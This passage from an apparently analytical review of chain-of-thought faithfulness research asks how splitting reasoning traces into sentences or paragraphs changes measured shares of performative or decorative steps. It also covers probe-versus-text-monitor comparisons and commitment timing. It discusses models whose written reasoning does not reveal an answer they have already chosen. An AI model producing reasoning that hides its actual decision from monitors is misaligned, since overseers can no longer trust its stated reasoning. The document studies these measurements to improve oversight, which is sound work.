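*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tracks how uncertain a model's answer is as its reasoning proceeds, splits traces at blank lines and allows at most eight units. Any text after the seventh unit goes into the eighth. About half of the study's MATH-500 reference traces had at least eight units before merging, and the longest had 55. According to the study, the final uncertainty of a trace with merged units isn't comparable with that of a trace within the limit.

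The same cap would badly distort a performative fraction. Suppose a model writes 55 paragraphs and commits to its answer after the twentieth. If each paragraph counts separately, 35 of the 55, or 64%, are performative. With the cap, seven units are faithful and the last one is mixed. The performative fraction is then 1/8, or 12.5%, under "any" and "majority", and zero under "all". Even "any" lowers the fraction here, because almost all the merging happens in the part of the trace that contains the performative text.

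Merging sentences into steps of unequal size can change the measured fractions even when no step contains both faithful and performative sentences. If nine performative sentences form one paragraph and three faithful sentences each form their own, 75% of the sentences are performative but only 25% of the paragraphs are, whichever rule the researcher uses to label merged steps.

Large units can also leave a trace with too few steps to analyse. In one sample, the entropy study excluded 14 traces, 13 of them because splitting at blank lines produced fewer than two units. All 14 had at least two units when split at single line breaks. Across four models, the share of excluded traces ranged from zero to 14%, so the choice of unit affected which models lost data.

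### Applying a rule or judging again

So far, a rule has converted fixed sentence labels into paragraph labels. The results of this mechanical relabelling follow from arithmetic. However, researchers who use larger steps usually have a judge read those steps directly. The judge may reach a different conclusion about the same text because a longer step provides more context.

In the pen example, a judge who saw only the last sentence, "She did, and 20 − 12 is 8, so she gets 8 dollars", could easily mistake it for the calculation that determines the answer. If the unit also includes the "Wait" sentence before it, the calculation is obviously a recheck. But more context can also mislead, because an important calculation at the start of a paragraph may make empty remarks at the end look purposeful.

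Researchers can separate the effect of the merging rule from the effect of new judgments if they label the sentences, derive paragraph labels with a stated rule, and then have the same judge label the paragraphs afresh. Suppose that the sentence fraction is 50%, the "any" rule gives 75% for paragraphs, and the judge's new labels give 60%. The rule raises the fraction by 25 points, and the new judgments lower it by 15. Someone who compared only the sentence fraction with the judge's paragraph fraction would see a rise of 10 points and might conclude that the choice of unit has little effect.

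Showing the judge the whole trace in both conditions, with the unit to label marked, also keeps the surrounding text the same for sentences and paragraphs. Any remaining difference then comes from how the judge handles the larger unit.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, made one of the few direct comparisons of sentence and paragraph labels. They sorted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and other models into 17 mental processes, such as deduction, generating hypotheses and checking for errors. Their main analysis treats each paragraph as a step, and a step can have several labels. Their language-model judge receives the whole trace with its steps numbered, so it has the full context whether the steps are sentences or paragraphs.

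They repeated the analysis on 100 randomly chosen traces, this time splitting them into sentences:

| | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Units with a single category | 73.2% | 89.0% |

The overall distribution of categories remained similar. The largest changes were a rise of 6.15 percentage points for deduction and a fall of 3.34 points for organising information, which includes restating earlier results. Chen and colleagues say this is expected, because long derivations split into many sentences, while organising information often spans a whole paragraph. They conclude that paragraphs are a reasonable compromise between detail and cost.

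The direction of these changes fits the counting method. If a paragraph contains three sentences of deduction, one of which also organises information by restating an earlier result, each category gets one count. When the paragraph is split into sentences, deduction gets three counts and organising information still gets one. Splitting therefore raises the share of categories that fill whole paragraphs and lowers the share of those that appear briefly.

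The comparison is reassuring only about a small change of unit, because the average paragraph had 1.63 sentences and many must have been single sentences already. Even so, more than a quarter of the paragraphs had more than one category. The percentages imply about 30 of these mixed paragraphs per trace before the split and about 20 mixed sentences after it.

The evidence is also indirect, because the labels describe mental processes, not faithfulness. The category closest to performative reasoning is checking for errors, and its share cannot have changed by more than the largest changes that Chen and colleagues report. But their labels do not separate performative checks from useful ones, so the share that a judge would call performative could change a lot while the share of checking stays stable.

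Li and colleagues compare readout and text, using labels closer to the ones this report covers. They tested their automatic step splitter against human annotations of 350 traces. The automatic and human step counts differed by at most one in 91.1% of traces, and the boundary F1 was 0.87. When they replaced the automatic boundaries with the human ones, measured agreement between readout and text changed by less than 0.02, and fewer than 4% of steps changed category.

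This shows that modest errors in boundary positions do little harm to their results. The human steps were about as large as the automatic ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether step size matters. Testing that would require comparing these steps with single sentences or with blocks of several paragraphs.

In another check, Li and colleagues had three language models read 300 cases and label the main kind of mismatch in each whole case, rather than in each step. Of these labels, 82% were "premature convergence", meaning that the model being studied settles on its answer well before the text states it. In the step-by-step count, premature convergence made up only 1.4% of mismatches, compared with 58% for text that continues after the model has committed to its answer.

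Both descriptions can be true of the same trace. A model that commits early converges prematurely once, and may then write dozens of steps that change nothing. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap, along with overlapping categories and the lack of definitive human labels. They also argue that the gap shows how convincing performative text looks to a reader. That may be so, but the judges and the step counts used different unit sizes and different sources of labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed to the gap.

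No published study appears to label the steps of the same traces as faithful or performative at several unit sizes. Gwak and colleagues note that explicit tests of how researchers divide reasoning into steps are still limited in the wider field.

### When every step has to pass

The nearest thing to such a study gives its verdict on whole outputs. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, test faithfulness by planting a bad argument in a model's reasoning. The test has three stages:

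1. The model solves a problem normally.
2. The researchers place a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue.
3. A judge, OpenAI's o3 model, reads both outputs and records which answer the reasoning, any explanation after it and the final answer each support.

An output is consistent if all its parts support the same answer, or if any part that switches to a different answer identifies the flaw that justifies the switch. The model is faithful on that problem if both outputs are consistent and the planted argument changed either its final answer or the answer its reasoning supports. Han and colleagues count only problems where the planted argument contradicts the model's original reasoning.

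The main benchmark treats all the reasoning in an output as one block. A pilot with two models also split the reasoning at line breaks and list items, and required each step to be consistent with the next.

| Model | Tasks | Faithful, by block | Faithful, by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All seven | 58.46% | 30.70% |
| The same | Mathematics | 33.03% | 18.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | All seven | 73.29% | 47.17% |
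| The same | Mathematics | 47.87% | 35.89% |

The smaller model loses nearly half its score, and the larger one loses more than a third. Han and colleagues call the drop mechanical, since one inconsistent step makes the whole output inconsistent and each additional step adds another chance of failure.

This conjunction effect is the "all" rule applied to a whole trace, which passes only if every step passes. If each step passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, a trace of *n* steps passes with probability *q*^*n*. At 98% consistency per step, a trace of 10 steps passes 82% of the time, one of 50 steps 36% of the time, and one of 100 steps 13% of the time. As with mixed paragraphs, clustering weakens the effect, because five failures in a row still fail only one trace.

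The step-based score can fall sharply even when nearly every step is consistent, and this is enough to explain the pilot's results. If the two outputs for a problem contain 50 steps in total, the smaller model's score would fall from 58% to 31% with 98.7% of its steps consistent, and the larger model's would fall from 73% to 47% with 99.1% consistent.

Some of those failures may come from the judge. In a check against human annotators, o3 correctly identified which answer a part supported about 95% of the time. If it were equally accurate on single steps, and any error made the whole trace fail, a perfectly consistent trace of 10 steps would pass only 61% of the time. Single steps could be harder to judge than whole blocks, since a step that sets up an equation may not support any answer yet.

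Han and colleagues argue that tasks still rank similarly by difficulty in the two versions. Mathematics and programming score low in both, while legal questions and reading comprehension score higher. The rank correlation between the versions is 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. But each correlation is based on only seven tasks, and two unrelated rankings of seven items would reach at least 0.57 about 10% of the time and at least 0.68 about 6% of the time. The agreement is encouraging but weak, and it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are comparable.

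They favor blocks mainly for practical reasons. They wanted to compare 12 models, and step splitting is fragile because it depends on how each model formats its output. Scoring by block avoids this problem. They also argue that users read a trace as one justification for an answer, so the block is closer to what a user has to trust.

These are good reasons for a benchmark that compares models, but a single verdict on a block leaves out what happens inside it. A model might argue for one answer, switch to another without explanation and then return to the first. The judge would probably record one answer for the whole block, and the output would pass. The step-based version would catch both switches. A verdict on a block also can't show where the reasoning went wrong or what share of it was performative.

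Merging can also make opposite patterns cancel out. Chen and colleagues saw this when they merged categories instead of steps. Generating hypotheses was about 4 percentage points more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and recalling analogies was about 3 points more common. When they combined these with two other processes into a category called "suggestion", the difference between right and wrong traces was 0.3 points.

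A very high score on large units therefore calls for some caution. Han and colleagues scored Qwen3-32B's outputs by block and found that 99% were consistent when no argument was planted. They take this to mean that the model's own explanations are coherent and that failures appear only under intervention. But each output had only two or three parts to compare, so most of the places where the model could have contradicted itself were inside the reasoning block.

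## Does altering longer steps give a different causal share?

Altering longer steps usually changes the share of steps that affect the answer, and the share can go up or down. The causal test alters or deletes more text at a time when steps are longer. A researcher who moves from sentences to paragraphs has to run the experiment again, because the new labels come from the intervention itself and can't be derived by merging the sentence labels.

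### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has a very low True-Thinking Score. They treat each sentence as a step and score it in three stages:

1. The model finishes its trace, and the researchers record its final answer.
2. They cut the trace straight after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in that final answer.
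3. They repeat the measurement with the sentence altered, with the earlier sentences altered, and with both altered.

To alter a sentence, they add a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in it. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. In the earlier sentences they change only the numbers. This gives four confidences:

| Earlier sentences | Sentence being scored | Confidence |
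|---|---|---|
| As written | As written | *a* |
| As written | Altered | *b* |
| Altered | As written | *c* |
| Altered | Altered | *d* |

The difference *a* − *b* measures necessity, or how much the model needs the sentence when everything before it is intact. The difference *c* − *d* measures sufficiency, or how far the sentence can pull the model towards its answer when the earlier text no longer supports it. The score is the average size of the two effects:

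True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|*a* − *b*| + |*c* − *d*|)

Zhao and colleagues measure whether the model uses a step, so a harmful step can score as highly as a helpful one.

The sufficiency half of the score matters most for repeated steps. Suppose a sentence restates a result the model has already worked out. Altering the sentence might leave the confidence at 0.98, so its necessity is zero. But if the earlier sentences are wrong, the correct restatement might raise the confidence from 0.10 to 0.50. The score is then 0.20, although the sentence adds nothing to the original trace.

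Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, so the two effects add up to no more than one percentage point of confidence. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps are decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations.

To check the scores, the researchers ranked Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps by score, removed some of them, and gave the model the shortened trace. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy, but removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of it. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects how much the steps matter. It also suggests that steps don't score low simply because other low-scoring steps can substitute for them, since accuracy would then fall when many of them are removed together.

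Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace length fell from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.

The pruning test doesn't support 0.005 as a natural boundary. Only about 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps fall below it, so removing half the steps also removes many that count as true thinking. Another experiment doesn't support it either. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps. Adding this difference to a step's activations could make a model use the step when it would otherwise ignore it. The difference had almost no effect when they computed it using steps scoring below 0.03 instead of high-scoring ones. They conclude that the model probably treats those steps much like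 zero-scoring steps. A threshold of 0.03 would give a larger decorative share for the same sentences.

### What happens to the score when sentences merge

Suppose sentence A comes just before sentence B, and A′ and B′ are their altered versions. With the rest of the earlier text intact, the necessity of B alone and of the two sentences as one step are:

B alone = conf(A, B) − conf(A, B′)

A and B merged = conf(A, B) − conf(A′, B′)

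The merged figure is larger by conf(A, B′) − conf(A′, B′), which is the effect of altering A when B is already wrong. Neither sentence's score includes this quantity, because Zhao and colleagues cut the trace before B begins when they score A. The sufficiency half has the same problem. The scores of a paragraph's sentences therefore don't determine the paragraph's score.

Merging sentences also changes how they are altered. A sentence with no numbers, such as "Subtract the cost from what she paid," has to be deleted when it is its own step. If it shares a step with a calculation, the same rule changes the numbers in the calculation and leaves the sentence intact. Testing the larger step could then miss an effect that testing the sentence alone would have found.

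A fixed threshold doesn't carry over to the new unit either. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences that each score 0.003, below the threshold, so all three count as decorative. If their effects have the same direction and add up, the paragraph scores 0.009 and counts as true thinking. The decorative share of the same text falls from 100% to zero.

Effects can also cancel when sentences are merged into a longer step. A model might make a slip that lowers its confidence in its eventual answer by 0.2, then write a correction that raises it by 0.2. Each sentence affects the answer, but the model may be equally confident whether both are present or both are altered, so the merged step could score close to zero. Anyone who scores paragraphs has to set the threshold again, for example by finding the score below which removing paragraphs leaves accuracy unchanged.

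### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a simpler test that needs no access to a model's confidence. They had 16 models solve problems step by step, split the responses into sentences, and dropped sentences shorter than 15 characters. They then ran two tests on each remaining sentence:

- For necessity, they removed the sentence, gave the model the question and the other sentences, and checked whether the answer changed.
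- For sufficiency, they gave the model the question and that sentence alone, and checked whether it reached the same answer.

Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer on their own. The combined score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), is highest when removing any one sentence changes the answer and no single sentence recovers it.

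The results vary widely. The math problems below come from GSM8K, and the sentiment task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Sentiment | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
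| GPT-5.4 | Sentiment | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |

All three quantities depend on the size of a step. The examples here are invented four-sentence traces from a model that can't answer from the question alone. Sentence E settles the answer by itself, and sentence N has no effect. Sentence D appears twice, and either copy is enough to settle the answer. Sentences A and B settle it only when both are present. A slash marks a boundary between steps.

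| Steps | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| E / N / N / N | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| EN / NN | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| D / D / N / N | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| DD / NN | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| D / N / D / N | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| DN / DN | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N / A / B / N | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| NA / BN | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N / AB / N | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |

If only one of four sentences is essential, necessity is 1/4 when each sentence is a step and 1/2 when the sentences are grouped into two paragraphs and each paragraph is a step. In general, with one essential sentence among *n*, using steps of *k* sentences raises necessity from 1/*n* to *k*/*n*.

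When D is duplicated, however, removing either copy alone doesn't change the answer, so each sentence has a necessity of 0. Removing the paragraph that contains both copies does change the answer, so the paragraph has a necessity of 1. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs still look unnecessary. Real traces often repeat a result many sentences later, in a check or a summary, so removing whole paragraphs will reveal some duplicated steps and miss others.

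Longer steps are also more likely to be sufficient, because they contain more of what the model needs, and this lowers the combined score. Sentences A and B score 0.50 when they are separate steps. Depending on where the paragraph boundaries fall, the score rises to 1 or drops to 0.22. If a model depended completely on its trace and the whole trace were one step, necessity and sufficiency would both be 1 and the combined score would be 0. Basu and Chakraborty avoid this case by excluding traces with fewer than two steps.

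The 1/*n* effect also complicates comparisons between models. On GSM8K, Basu and Chakraborty report a necessity of 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote an average of 2.8 steps per problem, and 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote 7.0. The percentages make Claude look slightly more dependent on its steps, but multiplying each by the model's average step count reverses the order, giving roughly 0.13 necessary steps per trace for Claude and 0.25 for DeepSeek.

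### Does low necessity rule out redundancy?

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model with several ways of reaching the answer could look decorative under their test, but they argue that this can't explain the lowest scores. If a trace contains *k* independent routes, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so they infer that necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a short review.

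If necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/necessity, so the inequality sets a maximum number of routes, not a minimum. A necessity of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 routes, but it is also consistent with two.

The bound is also too loose to be useful. Suppose a model works out Ana's change by subtracting 12 from 20, then separately by counting up from 12 to 20. Deleting a step from either route leaves the other intact, so the answer is still 8. When two complete routes share no steps, deleting any single step can leave the answer unchanged, so necessity is zero, not one half, and adding more routes doesn't change that.

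Basu and Chakraborty make the same mistake with higher scores when they take MiniMax's 37% to imply about three routes. If every trace had three complete and separate routes, necessity would be zero. A score of 37% is better evidence that many traces have only one route, or that their routes share steps.

These results don't show that GPT-5.4 needs its reasoning to classify reviews. The prompt in both tests includes the review, and a capable model can probably classify a short review without reasoning first. That would explain why almost any sentence seems sufficient and almost none seems necessary. The trace could well be decorative, but deleting single sentences can't distinguish that from a case where the model uses the trace but can reach the answer another way when a sentence is missing.

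Removing the whole trace is a better test of whether a model depends on its reasoning than removing one sentence. Basu and Chakraborty asked models to answer without any reasoning, using 100 examples for each model and task. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified reviews about as accurately without a trace as with one, which supports the view that its reasoning is decorative on that task. But in mathematics, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 96% with a trace to 2% without one, even though removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

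If those figures are right, the trace as a whole is essential, but almost any single sentence in it is dispensable. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and suggest that the trace's structure helps but its steps are interchangeable. Repeated intermediate results would produce the same pattern.

The 2% may be unreliable, because Kimi also scored only 3% on sentiment without a trace, when guessing between positive and negative would get about half the reviews right. Many of its direct answers were probably missing or in a form that the researchers' program couldn't read. Basu and Chakraborty still got 0% with stricter formatting instructions, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a model that couldn't reason would still guess correctly fairly often.

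### Errors unrelated to the unit

Extracting the answer correctly can matter more than choosing the right step size. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tasks, models sorted news stories into topics. The first program for extracting answers looked for topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world", so it picked up passing mentions of that word in the model's reasoning. After they corrected it to look at the last three lines first, Claude's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and its necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

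The model and the steps had not changed. A deletion that removes or exposes a stray keyword looks the same as one that changes the answer. Low accuracy with high necessity is therefore a warning sign, and it still appears in some of the final results. On medical questions from the MedQA benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 42% accuracy and 65% necessity.

Basu and Chakraborty say that the model really reached wrong conclusions there. But in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) measured 89% accuracy for the same model on 100 questions from the same benchmark. Only about 10% of its steps changed the answer. They intervened differently, redacting each step's content from the original question instead of deleting a sentence from the trace. This could explain some of the gap in necessity, but not why the model got so many more questions right before any step was removed.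 A problem with prompts, cut-off responses or answer extraction seems more likely.

The medical results also show why it helps to count changes in both directions. Removing steps lowered ChatGPT's average accuracy by two percentage points, so harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones overall. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, because removals "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones. Those two rates have different denominators. ChatGPT initially answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so there were many more answers to damage than to rescue.

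### Why sentences?

*Thought Anchors* makes the main case for using sentences as the unit of causal tests. It argues that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several reasoning steps, and that they often match the steps a language model would pick out. In a post about the work, lead authors Bogdan and Macar add that a sentence often states a single proposition and that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. They call sentences a reasonable starting point and expect that later work may find better ways to divide a trace.

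These are sensible reasons, but the study doesn't repeat its analysis with paragraphs to test them. It covers 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of 10 hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

One of its examples shows what altering a whole paragraph could hide. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first it works towards 20, since each of the five digits usually takes four binary digits. Then, in sentence 13, it suggests converting the number to decimal, which leads it to notice that the first binary digit is a zero and to reach the correct answer, 19. When the researchers had the model write a different sentence 13, it usually got the answer wrong. Altering a paragraph that contained both that sentence and the conversion would probably also have a large effect, but it wouldn't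 show whether the suggestion or the arithmetic was responsible.

The result also depends on the type of intervention. The researchers also made the model answer immediately after each sentence, and calculations then had the largest effects. When they let the model continue reasoning, sentences that plan or express uncertainty had larger effects than calculations. The difference arises because a plan may not help a model that has to answer immediately, while a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen the plan. The True-Thinking Score is also based on immediate answers, so it may understate the effect of plans.

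Letting the model continue creates a different problem, because it may write the missing idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many times researchers have to intervene before an idea stops coming back, and measures the idea's effect when it is absent from the entire trace. The unit is then an idea rather than a stretch of text, so it can cover duplicates that are too far apart for a paragraph to include.

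### Tests that remove more than one sentence

No study appears to have deleted both single sentences and whole paragraphs from the same traces and reported the causal share for each. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It split traces from four reasoning models at blank lines and before words such as "So" and "Wait", then joined any piece shorter than 12 words to the previous one. It used only traces that ended in a correct answer.

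Deleting one step at a time made the answer wrong for 0.9% of steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. The models differed greatly on MATH-500, where 62 of the 80 critical steps came from DeepSeek-R1. In each of the other three models, at most 0.5% of steps were critical.

The researchers also removed blocks from the end of each trace and had the model answer from the rest. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed the first 39% of its steps, on average, to answer MATH-500 problems correctly. But when they deleted steps one at a time, only 0.5% were critical.

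The text that remains after a deletion explains much of this gap. In another test, Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of the steps in traces by QwQ-32B, and a separate model could still extract the correct answer every time. Deleting an early step but leaving the end intact is a weak test because the model can usually copy the answer from the remaining text.

Other methods remove that text. Zhao and colleagues cut the trace straight after the step they are scoring. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupt one step and discard everything after it. They measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls, as a percentage of its preference with the clean trace. On GSM8K, two of their three models lost more than 96% of that preference on average. This isn't a share of steps, so it can't be compared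 directly with Zhai and colleagues' 4.1%. Some of the loss may also come from the missing later steps. But the result shows how strong a step's effect can look when no later copy of the step can make up for the corruption.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) keep sentences as the unit but remove many of them together. They chose problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. They removed answer-revealing sentences from each trace and kept only the shortest opening stretch that still led to the correct answer. They then deleted sentences from this stretch one at a time, without putting any back, as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the remaining text stayed plausible under the model.

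Depending on the model and benchmark, between 18% and 31% of the sentences in the opening stretch had to stay, far more than the share Zhai and colleagues found by deleting one step at a time. Some of the difference comes from a smaller denominator, because Nikankin and colleagues had already discarded the later text and the sentences that state the answer. The rest is what we would expect if steps are duplicated, since the model needs the remaining copy once the other is gone.

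The result also depends on the order in which sentences are removed. The range of 18% to 31% comes from using the model's internal signals to decide which sentences to try first. When a language model ranked the sentences by reading them, 31% to 43% had to stay. These percentages are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient set, since a better order might have removed more sentences.

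Two blocks of the same length can have quite different effects, because position matters as well as size. Hwang and colleagues removed blocks of 10% or more of a trace's tokens from its beginning, middle or end, and had the model answer again. Removing blocks from the middle changed the answer least. The researchers didn't compare blocks with single sentences.

Studies that shorten traces for training provide some indirect evidence about the effect of unit size. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares several ways of ranking text by importance before deleting the least important parts. Different rankings gave similar accuracy when whole steps were deleted. The rankings overlapped on 70% to 80% of the steps to keep, and it made little difference which of the other steps were deleted. The choice of ranking mattered a great deal when individual tokens were deleted, and under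 heavy compression accuracy collapsed with two of the rankings, especially in mathematics. Deleting scattered tokens can break the logic inside a step, so using a smaller unit isn't necessarily a gentler intervention.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) varies step size directly. It divides traces into fixed-length steps, estimates how much each contributes, and trains the model to write fewer steps that contribute little. The trained model scored 86.5% on MATH-500 with 350-token steps and 83.6% with 150-token steps. According to the study, many of the short steps seemed to contribute little, so training penalised them too heavily. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, increasing the step size from 350 to 650 tokens lengthened the average trace from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens and reduced accuracy from 33.9% to 29.0%.

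The AIME difference is small for a set of only 30 problems, and even the 150-token steps are several times longer than a typical sentence. Still, the explanation for the MATH-500 result fits how necessity depends on step length, since cutting the same text into shorter steps tends to leave a larger share of them with little effect of their own.

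## Does the unit change when a model appears to have decided?

Step size can change when a model appears to have decided, but not when it actually settled on its answer, because the trace is finished before researchers cut it into steps. They usually take one reading per step, at its end. Many also define a decision by how many steps early it came, or by how much the model's confidence moved within a step. Labels that depend on the recorded moment can therefore change with step size too.

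### Where the readings fall

Suppose a model settles on its answer in the first sentence of a six-sentence paragraph. A reading taken after every paragraph detects the decision five sentences later than one taken after every sentence, and those five sentences are counted as reasoning that came before the decision. If decisions are equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the recorded moment is half a step late on average.

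The choice of step matters most when models decide very early. Zhai and colleagues removed steps from the end of traces and counted as redundant everything after the shortest opening that still gave the correct answer. In six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median length of this opening was one step, the minimum their definition allows. A trace of *N* steps that needs only the first has a redundancy of 1 − 1/*N*, which is 90% for 10 steps. If a finer rule cut every step in two and the first half-step were enough, the same trace would score 95%. The true figure could even be 100%, because the definition doesn't cover a model that can answer with no steps.

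The result also depends on what counts as a decision. Zhai and colleagues count the first correct answer as the decision, even if the model would get the problem wrong a few steps later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule on arithmetic problems: a model has committed only once its direct answers stay correct for the rest of the trace. The models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but their direct answers got worse partway through the reasoning, and stable commitment came near the end. For some of these traces, Zhai and colleagues' rule would place the decision at the very beginning instead of near the end.

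Under the first-correct rule, extra readings can only leave the recorded moment unchanged or move it earlier, but under the stability rule they can also move it later. Suppose the forced answers after four sentences are right, right, wrong and right. With two-sentence paragraphs, readings come only after the second and fourth sentences, so under the stability rule the model appears to have committed by the end of the first paragraph. With a reading after every sentence, it appears to commit only at the fourth.

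Researchers don't always test the model after every reasoning step. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions into sentences, about 120 per decision, but tests at most 80 stopping points for each. It defines commitment as the earliest tested point after which the model's preferred action never changes. The longest piece of reasoning has 9,733 tokens, so 80 evenly spaced tests would be about 120 tokens apart, or eight sentences of average length. If the preferred action changed and changed back between two tests, the tests would miss it. With tests this far apart, how precisely commitment can be timed depends on the spacing of the tests, not the length of a sentence.

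Scalena and colleagues note that even a reading after every sentence can miss the point where a model commits to an answer, because it may commit mid-sentence. They say finer units would probably move the boundary earlier in some traces, but found that such tests would take too much compute to run.

### Measuring slopes instead of steps

The main measure in *Reasoning Theater* doesn't count steps. Boppana and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer four-option questions from two benchmarks, MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. They split the traces into paragraphs at blank lines, and compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

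- An attention probe reads the model's activations over all the tokens so far and learns which of them to weight most. On MMLU-Redux, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. A simpler probe that reads one token at a time managed 32%, when guessing would give 25%.
- For forced answering, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the four options at the cut.
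- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and names the option the model seems to be heading for. Its instructions are not to solve the question itself, and to return "N/A" if the text shows no clear direction.

When the probe is accurate and the monitor is not, the model appears to have chosen an answer without revealing it. In their summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues define performativity as this difference in accuracy at a given point. The paper's "performativity rate" is instead the average difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves, one for each method. They get these curves by grouping readings into bins that each cover 5% of the trace and fitting a quadratic to each method's accuracy.

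| Model | Benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers measure the difference between the slopes of probe and monitor accuracy, not the fraction of steps that are performative. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate throughout a trace and the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 30% to 90%. The probe's slope is zero and the monitor's is 0.6 per trace, so the rate is 0.6. If the monitor instead stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero despite the gap.

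The paper describes the rate as information gained per step, but the figures make sense only as slopes over the whole trace, not as gains per paragraph or per bin. With 20 bins, a difference of 0.417 in each would add up to more than 8, and accuracy can't rise by more than 1.

Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping each trace as soon as the probe was 95% confident. This saved 33% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 68% on MMLU-Redux, with almost no loss of accuracy. These percentages are much closer to a fraction of performative text than DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which does not mean that 1.2% of its reasoning there is performative. They also don't depend on paragraph boundaries, because the probe can take a reading at any token.

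### What relative position protects against

Placing readings by relative position removes the most obvious effect of step size. If a finer rule cut every paragraph in two, there would be twice as many readings, but the midpoint of the trace would not move. The slope over the whole trace would stay about the same, while the slope per step would halve. Relative position also lets researchers compare a trace of 20 paragraphs with one of 400.

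When researchers measure position by step number, a rule that cuts some parts of the trace more finely than others gives those parts more of the scale than their share of the text. Suppose a model writes ten one-line equations, settles on its answer, and then checks it in two long paragraphs. By step number, the decision comes after 10 of 12 steps, or 83% of the way through, although most of the text may still be to come.

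A short trace of, say, eight paragraphs also can't fill all 20 bins, so neighbouring bins may contain readings from different questions. Boppana and colleagues fitted the quadratic curves partly to smooth out the resulting variation, which was worst for GPT-OSS because it wrote fewer steps.

Averaging over questions can also hide how the model decides on each one. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods rises gradually over the trace. This could happen because the model becomes gradually more confident on each question, or because it switches suddenly on each question, at points spread evenly over the traces.

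Relative position also depends on how much text follows the decision. A model that settles on an answer after 500 tokens and stops at 1,000 has decided halfway through. If it had written another 1,000 tokens of checks, the same decision would have come a quarter of the way through. Relative position is therefore appropriate for measuring how much of a trace is performative, but not how much reasoning the model needed.

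### Comparing the readout with the text at every step

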